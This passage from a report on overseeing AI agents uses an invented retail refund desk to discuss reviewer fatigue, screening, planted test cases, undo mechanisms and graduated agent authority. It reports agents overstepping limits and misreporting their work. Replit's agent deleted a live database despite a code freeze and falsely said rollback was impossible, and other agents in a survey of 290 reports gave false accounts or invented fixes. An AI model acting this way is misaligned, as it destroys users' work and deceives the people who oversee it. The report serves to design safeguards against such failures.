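| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The optimum of 64% to 72% isn't a target for a company. Turan chose mostly difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block. At a desk where 2% of proposals are wrong, the best share could be very different. Turan also assumed a fatigue curve without measuring any human reviewers, and he says that the result follows from that curve.

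Turan's model overestimates how much reviewers catch, judging by Anthropic's tests. It assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything and an exhausted one still catches 20%, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in their sessions. Anthropic's data do support the model's assumption that reviewers catch less as they tire.

The result also depends on the order of the reviews. In the model, reviewing a request can only tire the reviewer for later ones. If she reviewed the riskiest requests first, adding low-risk ones at the end could never make the system less safe. A coding agent usually needs an answer before it can continue, so its user can't sort the requests. But refunds can wait a few hours, so the retailer can put the riskiest at the top of the clerk's morning queue and still have her review the others later.

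### Remedies and their evidence

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects many remedies from research on automation. It is a position paper and doesn't test any of them on people who supervise agents, so a company should treat them as ideas to try out.

Sending approvers fewer, better requests has the most support, though all of it is indirect. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, and Wu and colleagues' automated approver did better when it had information about an action's effects. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all its changes together. At the refund desk, the clerk might get one request covering everything a customer has claimed on an order, with the courier's record beside it, instead of a separate request for each of three lamps.

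Automated screening can further reduce the number of requests that approvers review. Each month, a clerk at the invented desk reviews 1,800 proposed refunds of $100 to $500, of which 36 are wrong. If she catches only 13.6% of the wrong ones, as the testers did, she stops about five. Suppose the retailer adds a screening model that flags 80% of the wrong refunds and 5% of the correct ones, and the clerk reviews only the refunds it flags.

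| Invented month of 1,800 proposed refunds | Clerk reviews all | Clerk reviews flagged ones |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds she reviews | 1,800 | 117 |
| Share of these that are wrong | 2% | 25% |
| Her catch rate on these | 13.6% | 60% |
| Wrong refunds stopped | 5 | 17 |
| Cost of her reviews, at $4 each | $7,200 | $468 |

The 60% is an assumption. She would have more time and more reason to look closely, because she would get only about four requests a day and one in four would be wrong. Even if 60% is too high, screening stops more wrong refunds than the old method as long as she catches more than about 17% of the wrong requests sent to her.

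Under this arrangement, no person sees the seven wrong refunds that the screening model fails to flag, so the clerk should also review a small random sample of unflagged requests, without knowing which ones they are. The model also tends to repeat its errors, so if it misreads one kind of claim, customers can keep making claims of that kind. The retailer should therefore still send the largest and most unusual refunds to a person, whatever the model's output, and keep the fixed limits on amounts and recipients, which don't depend on anyone's attention.

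The evidence for rotation and breaks is weaker. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that shorter stints might help, but the experiment didn't test whether a break restores attention. Rotation is easy to arrange at the refund desk, where three clerks can each review 20 requests a day between other tasks instead of one clerk reviewing 60. The clerks will also stay in practice at deciding claims themselves, a skill that Mitchell and colleagues expect people to lose if they only approve an agent's work.

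Short review times can be a sign that clerks are approving claims without checking them properly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether people take longer over complicated cases. If a clerk approves a $450 claim in eight seconds, she probably hasn't opened the photograph. But an experienced clerk may be quick because she knows where to look, and setting a minimum review time may only make clerks wait. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. The retailer should use review times to decide which cases to look at again, not to rank its clerks.

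Planted test cases are deliberate errors that a company mixes in with real work. Anthropic's experiment was in effect one large test of this kind, and it shows that planted cases can reveal a problem that approval rates don't show. The experiment didn't test whether they also make people more careful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving approvers who miss test cases a break, a change of task or more training. They also recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny.

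### Measuring a company's own catch rate

A company needs its own catch rate, the share of wrong proposals its clerks refuse, to calculate when a review is worth its cost. It can't get this from the approval rate, which doesn't show whether clerks refused the right proposals.

The most direct test is to plant wrong proposals and count how many the clerks stop. These should copy mistakes the agent has made, such as refunding an item the customer kept or treating a late parcel as a lost one. An obvious error, such as a $499 refund for a $12 bulb, would make the clerks look better than they are. The payment system must block each planted proposal even if a clerk approves it, and no customer should receive a message about it. The retailer should tell its clerks beforehand that it uses test cases, but not when, and should use the results to judge the process before judging any individual clerk.

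The retailer also has to keep the test cases rare. With 60 requests a day and 2% of them wrong, clerks see about one real mistake a day, so even one planted case a day nearly doubles the number of mistakes they see. If the clerks become more alert because mistakes are more common, the test overestimates their usual catch rate.

If the company plants one case a day, it will have 90 in a quarter. If clerks stop 45 of them, the measured catch rate is 50%, and the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If they stop 12, the measured rate is 13%, and the true rate is probably between about 8% and 22%. Either result is precise enough to show whether the assumed 50% was reasonable. The company can also compare catch rates for cases planted early and late in the day. With 30 cases in each third of the day, it could detect a fall from 60% to 20%, but probably not one from 17% to 5%.

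Auditing real decisions is a useful check on the planted cases because it includes mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Suppose clerks refuse 30 of the 1,800 refunds proposed in a month. A supervisor rechecks all 30 and finds that 18 of the proposed refunds were wrong. She then rechecks a random 300 of the 1,770 they approved and finds three wrong, which suggests about 18 among all the approvals. The clerks therefore stopped 18 of about 36 wrong refunds, a catch rate of about 50%.

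This estimate is much less certain than it looks. Three errors in 300 are compatible with about 6 to 51 wrong approvals in the month, so the catch rate could be anywhere from roughly 26% to 75%. The audit also showed that 12 of the 30 refusals were mistakes, which planted errors can't reveal, and those customers should get their money.

The screening model is easier to test than the clerks, whose results can change when they are tired or recognize that a case is artificial. The retailer can run hundreds of closed cases with known answers through the model in an afternoon, and again after each update. The tests should include the planted cases that the clerks have already reviewed. If the model and the clerks tend to miss the same ones, more reviewers of either kind won't help much, and the retailer should give both better evidence, such as the courier's delivery photograph.

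## Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

Even careful clerks and a good screening model will miss some wrong refunds, and nobody reviews small refunds before the agent pays them. The retailer therefore has to be able to stop the agent quickly and repair what it has done. Much of the repair depends on whether the retailer began keeping backups and logging old values before launch.

### Four ways to recover

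A company can hold an agent's changes in a staging area until someone releases them. Once changes have taken effect, it can restore a snapshot (a saved copy of a whole system), reverse a single logged change, or take a compensating action to offset a change that can't be undone.

| Means | What it needs in advance | Example at the invented refund desk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | A place to hold changes, and a rule about who releases them | Card refunds wait until six in the evening, when payments go to the bank | Delays correct actions too |
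| Snapshot | Recent copies that the agent can't delete | Restore the case database to its state at noon | Erases everyone's later work |
| Reversing a logged change | A log with the old and new value of each record | Change a case label back | Can overwrite a later correction |
| Compensating action | A matching action for each tool, and the details it needs | Cancel store credit that the customer hasn't spent | May fail, or repair only part of the harm |

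Staging is the safest option because the change hasn't taken effect yet. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes an agent that a consultant, CJ Combs, helped a cleaning company install. The agent updates records of finished jobs and could overwrite a good record with a bad one, which might affect payouts. Combs added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary buffer and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) applies staging to a whole task. Its system holds back the agent's outside effects until it has checked all the steps together. In the paper's tests, this revealed violations that other defences missed. Staging doesn't work for a step that needs an answer from outside, such as asking a customer for a photograph, because the agent has to send the message to get a reply.

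Reversing a logged change is more precise than restoring a snapshot because it affects only one record. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that companies should leave critical steps, such as updating a database, to fixed scripts. A script can write an "undo file" that contains the original state or the exact opposite operation. Before using this file, the software should check that the record still has the value the agent wrote, because restoring the old value would erase any correction a clerk has made since.

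### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot can repair damage that nobody logged, but restoring one returns the whole system to an earlier state. Suppose an agent corrupts 20 case records just after noon, and the retailer restores the noon copy at six. The 20 records are right again, but six hours of messages, orders and clerks' decisions are gone. Restoring the copy also doesn't reverse events outside the system. If the database includes payments, it will show customers who were paid after noon as unpaid, and the agent may pay them again.

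It is often better to restore the snapshot to a separate computer and copy back only the records that were damaged. The retailer should save the current state first, in case the restoration makes things worse or somebody needs to investigate what went wrong.

Before launch, the company has to set two limits. The recovery time objective is the longest it can go without the system. The recovery point objective is how much recent work it can accept losing, measured in time. If small refund requests arrive around the clock at about 11 an hour, the company could lose 267 requests with daily copies and about 11 with hourly copies. Restoring a copy and timing it is the only reliable way to check whether the company can meet both limits.

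The age of the oldest copy matters too, because some errors go unnoticed for weeks. Replit, which hosts software and sells a coding agent, gives customers on its Core plan seven days of history for a live database, according to its *Data recovery* documentation. Customers who discover a mistake after more than seven days need their own backup.

### Sagas

The usual method for compensating actions comes from database research. A database normally carries out a transaction completely or not at all, and it locks the records involved until the end. If the transaction takes hours or days, other users have to wait for those records. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect at once and has a compensating transaction that cancels its effect.

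Suppose an agent handles an order for a lamp in three steps before the parcel leaves:

1. It reserves a lamp in the stock database.
2. It charges the customer's card.
3. It books a courier.

The warehouse then finds that the last lamp is broken. The agent's software cancels the courier, refunds the card and releases the reservation, in that order. If it refunded the card first and then crashed, the courier might still deliver the lamp after the customer had got her money back. If it released the reservation first, another customer could reserve the same lamp.

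In general, a saga has steps T₁ to Tₙ, and each step Tᵢ before the last has a compensation Cᵢ. The system guarantees that it will run either all the steps or

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

where j is the last step it completed before the failure. In the lamp order, j is 3. The final step, dispatching the parcel, needs no compensation within the saga because the saga is complete once it succeeds.

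A compensation doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, the software cancels an airline seat reservation by subtracting one from the current number of reservations. It can't write back the old number, because other passengers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime. Similarly, if the agent's reservation reduced the lamps available from ten to nine and other customers then reserved three, the software should change six to seven. Writing back ten would list three reserved lamps as available.

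The system also has to save the code that performs the compensation and any data it will need, such as the reference number of the card payment. It records each command before acting on it, so that after a crash it can determine how much is left to cancel.

Compensations can fail too. If one contains a bug, it will probably fail on every attempt, leaving the system unable to finish or cancel the saga. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest either running a second version of the code that reaches the same result by another method or having a person repair the first. They admit that manual repair isn't elegant, but other work can continue in the meantime because the saga holds no locks.

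Sometimes it is better to finish an interrupted task than to undo it. If a server crashes after the agent has refunded 70 of the 120 customers in a product recall, the retailer should refund the other 50 instead of asking the first 70 for their money back.

### What nobody can undo

Some actions can't really be undone by a later one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents while they run, lists sending emails among them. The company can send a correction, but the customer has read the first message and may have acted on it. The company also can't take back data that someone has already copied. If a thief withdraws a refund in cash, the bank can't return the money from the empty account.

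When an action cannot be undone, an agent's access to it depends entirely on limits and approvals set beforehand. Staging helps only until the action is released. For example, a company can hold the agent's emails for ten minutes to give a clerk time to stop one, but nobody can recall an email once it is sent.

Actions by several agents at once are also hard to reverse. If one agent issues a voucher and another accepts it as payment for an order, cancelling the voucher leaves the order unpaid, so the software has to deal with both.

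### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests. SFist (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all code changes and told it to show him all proposed changes before making them. Lemkin also said that it fabricated reports and user data to cover up what had happened.

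He then asked about getting the data back. The agent falsely replied that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin later posted that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The Stack reported that Replit's quick-start guide already described how a rollback to an earlier checkpoint could also reverse database changes. The guide also warned that a rollback discards everything done since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits.

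Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but in a statement to IT Brew, Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, credited the checkpoints with the recovery. Both accounts may be right if Lemkin ran the rollback himself.

It is less clear why the agent gave the false answer. Purvis said it "hallucinated". Lemkin suspected that it had made the answer up or didn't know about the recovery options. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but that statement is weak evidence of the cause, as is the PocketOS agent's explanation of its deletion.

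The false answer could have done more damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it and started rebuilding the application, he would have lost days of work, and a later rollback would have erased what he rebuilt. An agent can also say that a backup exists when it doesn't.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune reports that he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit also made the agent search the company's documentation before it answers questions about recovery. That should improve the answers, but documentation doesn't show whether a particular backup is intact. To find out, someone has to look at the list of backups, ask the hosting company and try a restoration on a separate copy. Separating the databases is probably the most useful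 change because it doesn't depend on the agent's answers.

### The deleted television season

A case reported in October 2026 seems similar, but the evidence that an agent caused the deletion is weak. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent erased the finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a reality competition. The claim comes from anonymous sources who told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server.

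The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edited season was gone and moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. But Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reports that TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that an agent was responsible. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 later said that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff and no involvement of AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

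TV4 isn't a neutral party, and an employee giving an agent too much access could also count as a human factor. Still, a named official's denial outweighs an anonymous, undocumented claim, so a company shouldn't cite this as a case of an agent deleting data. The incident is better evidence of the need for working backups, since one would have saved the season whoever deleted it. Lindqvist said the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup system, and the editors have to start again from the surviving raw footage.

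### What 290 reports of misuse found

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described harm that someone had suffered, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. The reports covered 13 products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

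The researchers examined the consequences in the 207 reports of harm or attacks, leaving out of each count any report that lacked the information.

| Question | What the reports showed |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or changed files in 44%, deleted them in 39%, leaked secrets in 17% |
| How did it respond? | Carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, gave a false account in 11% |
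| Could the user recover? | Easily in 31%, with substantial effort in 29%, not fully in 40% |

Other reports also describe agents giving false answers, as Replit's did. In one, an agent erased a file and immediately said there had been no problems. In others, agents made up recovery steps or claimed to have fixed bugs that were still there.

The percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm, because people seldom post about a file they restored in a minute. Irreversible losses are probably overrepresented for the same reason. The researchers also used an agent to label the reports, though they reviewed its work by hand.

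Zhong and colleagues then built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores files) with staging and undo. The agent seems to be working on the real files, but YoloFS stores its changes separately and leaves the originals alone. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. The agent can go back to any earlier snapshot. When the agent has finished, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't do either itself. Abandoned steps stay on record, so the user can still find out what went wrong.

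Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file and blocks access if the user doesn't answer in time.

The researchers tested Claude Code with and without YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. For example, a tool for tidying code also deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks, and in the eleventh it inspected the program and asked the user first. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the changes in the other three, but they stayed in the staging area, so the original files were intact.

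Those three cases should be read with some caution. In one, a script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and Claude Code treated this as a normal part of the process. A user might also see it as normal, but the test didn't include any real users. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. A list of 300 changed files would be harder to review.

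Staging didn't slow users down on ordinary work. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it, and interruptions fell from an average of 0.9 per task to 0.4. This is good evidence that undo can replace many approvals, at least for files. YoloFS couldn't hold back or reverse an action that takes effect outside the computer, such as a refund.

### Undo for other kinds of action

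In 2024, Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed GoEX, an early design for undoing agents' actions across many kinds of tool. They argued that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than proposed code. An agent could therefore act first and let a person check afterwards, provided that the system could undo the action or had limited the possible damage.

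Several later systems develop parts of this idea, including two described in *POLAR* (2026). STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, records its actions in a stack, and a separate undo agent reverses them if the repair makes things worse. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the workflow, then runs them in reverse order after a failure. This saves programmers work, but a model that misinterprets the task may also write the wrong compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) instead looks for an existing operation to pair with each tool, such as a cancellation for a booking. For payments, the retailer should have a programmer write and test these pairs.

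There are few measurements of how well these methods work outside files. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *Robust Agent Compensation* couldn't use one benchmark to study side effects because that benchmark contained only read-only queries. A company that buys an agent with an "undo" feature should therefore test the feature on its own tools before relying on it.

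### When nobody knows whether an action went through

A company can't undo an action correctly until it knows whether the action happened. Suppose an agent requests a $40 refund, the payment system pays it, and the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives an error, and if it tries again, the customer gets $80.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle a lost confirmation in 12 simulated workflows, such as renewing a subscription and sending a wire transfer. Each trial was run twice, once normally and once with the confirmation lost. Two small language models completed 84% of the normal runs. Where the normal run had succeeded, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 47% of the time. When the surrounding software simply repeated a call after an error, 53% of the trials produced a duplicate.

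The newer models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 did no better, recovering in about 21% of cases with the same simple retries. Recovery improved with idempotency keys, which are codes that the agent's software attaches to requests so that the receiving service can recognise and ignore repeats. The two models recovered in 33% of cases when only some of the services recognised the keys, and in 97%, with no duplicates, when all of them did.

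Checking whether an action went through before retrying it also helps. On four of the workflows, this raised recovery from 43% to 75% when the action had been completed. When the action had stopped halfway, simple retries never worked, and checking first worked in only 26% of cases, because the software often couldn't detect the half-finished state or couldn't repair it.

UndoBench doesn't measure how well actions can be undone, despite its name, because Sah and colleagues left out snapshots and compensating actions. A user can't take a snapshot of a remote payment service, and the test gave the agents no compensating actions. The test used few workflows, and the exact rates depend on which services the researchers chose, but the main result doesn't depend on those rates. The retailer should attach a key to every refund, based on the case number and the amount, and make sure the payment system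 honours it.

### A faulty policy update at the refund desk

The following example of a recovery uses invented figures. Suppose the refund agent now works around the clock, and customers can choose store credit instead of a refund to their card. At noon, someone uploads a new version of the returns policy that leaves out a rule against refunds on clearance items. Over the next six hours, the agent issues 67 small refunds, about 11 an hour, and 20 of them (30%) are wrong. The wrong refunds average $40 each and total $800.

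None of the agent's limits stops this, since the amounts, recipients and daily total are all normal. The supervisor also misses it when checking at five, because each refund looks ordinary. At six the day's card payments go to the bank, and a few minutes later a clerk notices a refund on a clearance lamp.

The retailer then works through eight steps.

| Step | At the refund desk | Why it comes at this point |
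|---|---|---|
| Stop new actions | The clerk switches off refunds in the checking layer | More wrong refunds would go out during the investigation |
| Revoke credentials | The IT department cancels the agent's credential and blocks its renewal | The agent or a helper may have another route to the payment system |
| Settle actions in progress | One refund has no confirmation; the payment system shows that it went through | Nobody can list the damage while some results are unknown |
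| List the affected records | A program finds the 67 refunds made under the new policy and picks out the 20 on clearance items | Reversing without a full list misses some errors and undoes correct work |
| Reverse in dependency order | The program cancels each customer's return label, then the store credit | A customer could otherwise post the lamp back and have neither lamp nor credit |
| Reconcile with outside parties | A clerk compares the list with the bank's and the courier's records | A reversal may have failed on their side |
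| Tell those harmed | A clerk writes to the customers who lost their credit | She can now tell them exactly what happened |
| Restart with narrower authority | The old policy returns, and a clerk approves every refund for a week | The repair may be incomplete |

Any clerk should be able to stop the agent, but only a supervisor should be able to restart it. A false alarm does little harm because clerks can take over the small requests while the agent is stopped. Each hour's small requests take about 56 minutes to handle, so one clerk can just keep up during the day. The company should test the stop switch before launch and check that it works without relying on the agent.

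The program can find the 67 refunds quickly only because the log records the policy version behind each one. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect in this way to the records that justified it. Without that link, a clerk would have to reread every refund since the last day whose refunds everyone trusted. The company should not ask the agent which refunds were wrong, because it applied the faulty policy to all of them.

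The order of the steps can change. If the agent had leaked personal data, the retailer couldn't have waited until the seventh step to tell anyone, because the GDPR generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator after it learns of a breach.

Half of the wrong refunds went to store credit and half to cards. Suppose that three customers have already spent their credit.

| Refunds (invented) | Number | Amount | Recovered |
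|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | $1,880 | Left alone |
| Wrong, credit unspent | 7 | $280 | $280 |
| Wrong, credit spent | 3 | $120 | $0 |
| Wrong, paid to cards | 10 | $400 | $0 |

The retailer could ask the ten card customers to pay the money back. If a clerk spends 15 minutes on each customer, that costs $10 per customer, and if one in four pays, the retailer recovers an average of $10 per customer. It would gain nothing and annoy ten people who had done nothing wrong, so it writes off the $400. For the customers who received store credit, the retailer should check that the law and its own terms allow it to cancel the credit, because it told them the credit was theirs.

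Restoring the payment database to noon would have been much worse, because it would have erased the records of the 47 correct refunds along with the 20 wrong ones, while the money stayed on the customers' cards. If the supervisor had noticed the mistake at five, the card refunds would still have been waiting for the bank, and she could have cancelled the wrong ones at no cost.

The recovered $280 is 35% of the loss. If the retailer could expect to recover the same share of all its wrong refunds, the break-even point for a clerk's approval would rise from $400 to about $615. But one incident is a poor basis for that estimate, and if nobody noticed a fault for a month, there would be much less unspent credit to cancel.

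## Widening or withdrawing an agent's authority

After the faulty policy update, a clerk at the invented refund desk approves every refund for a week. The retailer then has to decide whether the agent may pay small refunds alone again. It made the same decision at launch and will face it again whenever someone proposes a higher limit. The decision is easier if the company has already decided what evidence an increase in authority requires and which events will reverse it. Few companies seem to do this. In TechRadar, the Basware executive writes that almost every deployment plan he sees describes how an agent's authority grows, but very few describe how it shrinks.

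### Four stages of authority

A new agent can work on paper beside the staff, then recommend, then act with approval, and finally act alone under a low ceiling.

| Stage | What the refund agent does | Evidence needed to move on (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | Records what it would do with real requests, while clerks decide them without seeing its answers | In 500 cases, the agent was wrong no more often than the clerks |
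| Recommending | Shows a clerk its recommendation; she decides and enters the refund | A random audit finds few wrong recommendations, and clerks still overrule most of those |
| Acting with approval | Prepares a refund that waits for a clerk | The limits pass their tests, staff have rehearsed stopping the agent, and 150 randomly audited proposals contain no error |
| Acting alone, up to $100 | Pays without review | A new audit of refunds in the next range, before each increase |

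Agreement with the clerks is a poor measure of the agent's accuracy in the first stage, because the clerks make mistakes too. Suppose the agent and the clerks disagree on 40 of the 500 cases, and a supervisor finds the agent wrong in 15 and the clerk wrong in 25. The supervisor couldn't tell from the 92% agreement rate alone that the agent made fewer of these mistakes. The supervisor should also recheck some cases where they agreed, since both may have misread the same rule.

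An agent whose actions are only recorded, not carried out, never receives an error from the payment system or an angry reply from a customer. The retailer has to test how the agent handles those situations in a copy of the system before giving it a live connection.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe similar stages and give a rule for moving between them. The agent has a separate stage for each skill, so it might write confirmations alone while its payments still need approval. The rule divides the agent's work into windows of consecutive outputs and calculates the share that a person had to correct:

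ρ(W) = corrected outputs in window W ÷ all outputs in window W

The agent moves up if ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier, ρ is at or below a fixed threshold, and a person has authorised the move. If the company has a validated way to score quality, a set share of the outputs must also reach a minimum score. The system moves the agent down automatically, without anyone's consent, when ρ rises above a second threshold or the agent's inputs become too unlike those it has handled before.

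Taken literally, the rule would hold back an agent that needed no corrections in either window, because zero isn't lower than zero. The fixed threshold seems sufficient without the required improvement. Because a low correction rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped reading, Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional test cases. Their pilot used another model to judge the quality of a system's answers on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and it didn't test the promotion rule.

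*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) adds a minimum number of review cycles before each promotion, so that one good week isn't enough to promote an agent. It also points out that outsiders can restrict an agent. For example, the retailer's bank may require a human signature even if the retailer doesn't.

The Basware executive recommends judging an agent by accuracy and rework rather than speed, because it may process invoices faster while causing more corrections and disputes with suppliers later.

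### How much a clean record proves

A successful demonstration shows that an agent can do a task. Reid and colleagues note that in many settings it matters more whether the agent succeeds consistently over repeated trials. A company can estimate this consistency from a random audit, but a short record without errors is weaker evidence of it than it seems.

If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

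(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The exact formula appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, which applies it to side effects in small medical trials. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Another medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommends the approximation for samples larger than 30.

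| Randomly audited cases, none wrong | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 150 | About 2% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

An agent that makes a mistake in every fiftieth case therefore has about a 5% chance of getting through 150 audited cases without one.

The bound depends on how the company runs the audit. One question in the guide to adverse effects is how thoroughly researchers looked for them, and it applies to refunds too. If the supervisor notices only half of the wrong refunds, 150 clean cases support an error rate below about 4%. The cases also have to be a random sample, because clerks who choose the cases themselves may pick the easy ones.

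The retailer also has to decide how many cases to audit before it starts. If it keeps auditing until it finds 150 clean cases in a row, any agent will pass eventually. An agent with a 2% error rate would pass after about 1,000 cases on average.

Requiring a perfect record also fails many good agents. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% would get through 150 cases without a mistake only 47% of the time. If the retailer instead audits 500 cases and accepts up to four errors, passing is still evidence that the error rate is below 2%, and the same agent passes about 89% of the time. At $4 a case, the larger audit costs $2,000 instead of $600. The extra $1,400 is probably worth paying if the alternative is months of unnecessary approvals.

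No feasible audit can rule out rare disasters, because the retailer would need three million cases without one to support a rate below one in a million. An action that could ruin the company therefore needs a fixed limit, even if the agent has a good record.

### Raising the ceiling from $100 to $400

Suppose a supervisor has audited 3,000 of the agent's small refunds and found no errors. The error rate is probably below 0.1%, so wrong refunds among the month's 8,000 small requests should cost less than about $320. A manager proposes raising the ceiling to $400, which would let the agent pay another 1,650 requests a month, averaging $199 each.

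The 3,000 small refunds are weak evidence of how the agent will handle larger ones. Larger orders more often contain several items, so the agent has to work out a partial refund. They also include more furniture and electronics, which have their own warranties and delivery rules. Larger refunds attract people who wouldn't cheat for $40. If the agent is wrong on 2% of the larger requests, the company will lose about $6,600 a month.

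The retailer should audit refund requests above $100 as a separate group, because a mixed sample would include too few of them. A random 150 from all requests up to $400 would contain about 26 above $100. Even if all 26 were clean, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 11%, which would cost about $36,000 a month. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, similarly applies the 3/n rule separately to groups such as women or older patients.

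The agent already prepares refunds in the new range, $100 to $500, for a clerk's approval, so the supervisor can audit a random sample of 150 proposals. She has to judge the agent's original version of each proposal, since the clerk may have corrected it.

The agent would probably fail the audit. In the invented figures used earlier for the desk, 2% of these proposals are wrong, so a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. The retailer would then look for the cause, perhaps missing courier records, fix it and audit a new sample drawn only from cases handled after the fix.

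If the agent passes, the retailer can raise the ceiling to $200 for a month before raising it to $400. It should keep auditing at each level, because fewer reviews may attract more false claims. The retailer would also have to raise the daily cap, but should raise it no more than the new refunds require.

### Events that should reduce authority

An agent's track record is evidence about one model working with particular tools, instructions and customers. If any of these changes, some of the evidence no longer applies.

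| Event | Why it matters | Response at the refund desk (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The record belongs to the old model | Run closed cases through the new version, then require approval until it passes a new audit |
| New tool | No past case shows how the agent uses it | Start the new action on paper and repeat the tests of the limits |
| Changed policy | The right answers have changed | A clerk approves the first 20 refunds under the new policy |
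| Breached cap | The software that enforces the cap has failed | Stop the agent until every limit passes its test |
| Rising reversals | The agent, the customers or the policy may have changed | Lower the ceiling while someone finds the cause |

*Soei* (2026), a proposal for overseeing coding agents, also replays test cases after a change and automatically lowers an agent's level if its results get worse. A new model may be better on average but worse at one kind of claim, so the retailer should ask its vendor for the option to stay on a fixed version until the tests are done.

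Reviewing the first 20 refunds after a policy change would take a clerk two hours. In the clearance incident, 30% of the refunds under the faulty policy were wrong. Even if the clerk caught only half of the wrong refunds, she would have had about a 96% chance of stopping at least one among the first 20. The agent handles 11 requests an hour, so the retailer would have found the fault within about two hours instead of six.

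Exceeding a cap is more serious than reaching it. If the agent reaches the $15,000 cap on the Monday after a sale, the software has worked as intended, and a supervisor only has to check why the day was so busy. If the bank's records show $15,400, the software has let through payments it should have refused, and the retailer can't rely on the software's other limits either.

Reversals vary from week to week, so a company needs to know how much variation is normal. Suppose clerks usually reverse ten of the agent's refunds a week. Chance alone would produce 14 or more reversals in about one week in seven, but 20 or more in only about one week in 290, so a trigger at 20 would rarely give a false alarm. Weber and Taneja distinguish several possible causes of a change in reversals. The agent may have become worse, the experts' practice may have moved on, or the company may have changed what it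 counts as an error. The company should return to an earlier version only if the agent has become worse.

An agent can also change without an update if it stores notes or instructions from past cases. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats such learning as a possible reason to reassess the agent's authority. A company may have to reduce an agent's authority even if the agent stays the same. In Shajari's example, a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets, and a severe disruption makes those tests irrelevant. The company can then lower the agent's trading limits, require approval or restrict it to making recommendations. At the refund desk, a wave of organised fraud could also make earlier tests irrelevant.

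Reducing an agent's authority also has to affect actions already in the queue. Suppose the agent prepares a $300 refund at two o'clock, to be paid at six, and a supervisor lowers the agent's refund limit from $400 to $100 at three. If the payment software treats the refund as already approved, the refund will still go out. Shajari's design numbers each state of authority and attaches the number to every permission. When the authority changes, the number goes up, and the software rejects actions that carry the old one. Shajari tested this only in simulated trading, but checking a payment again just before it goes out is sensible in any payment system.

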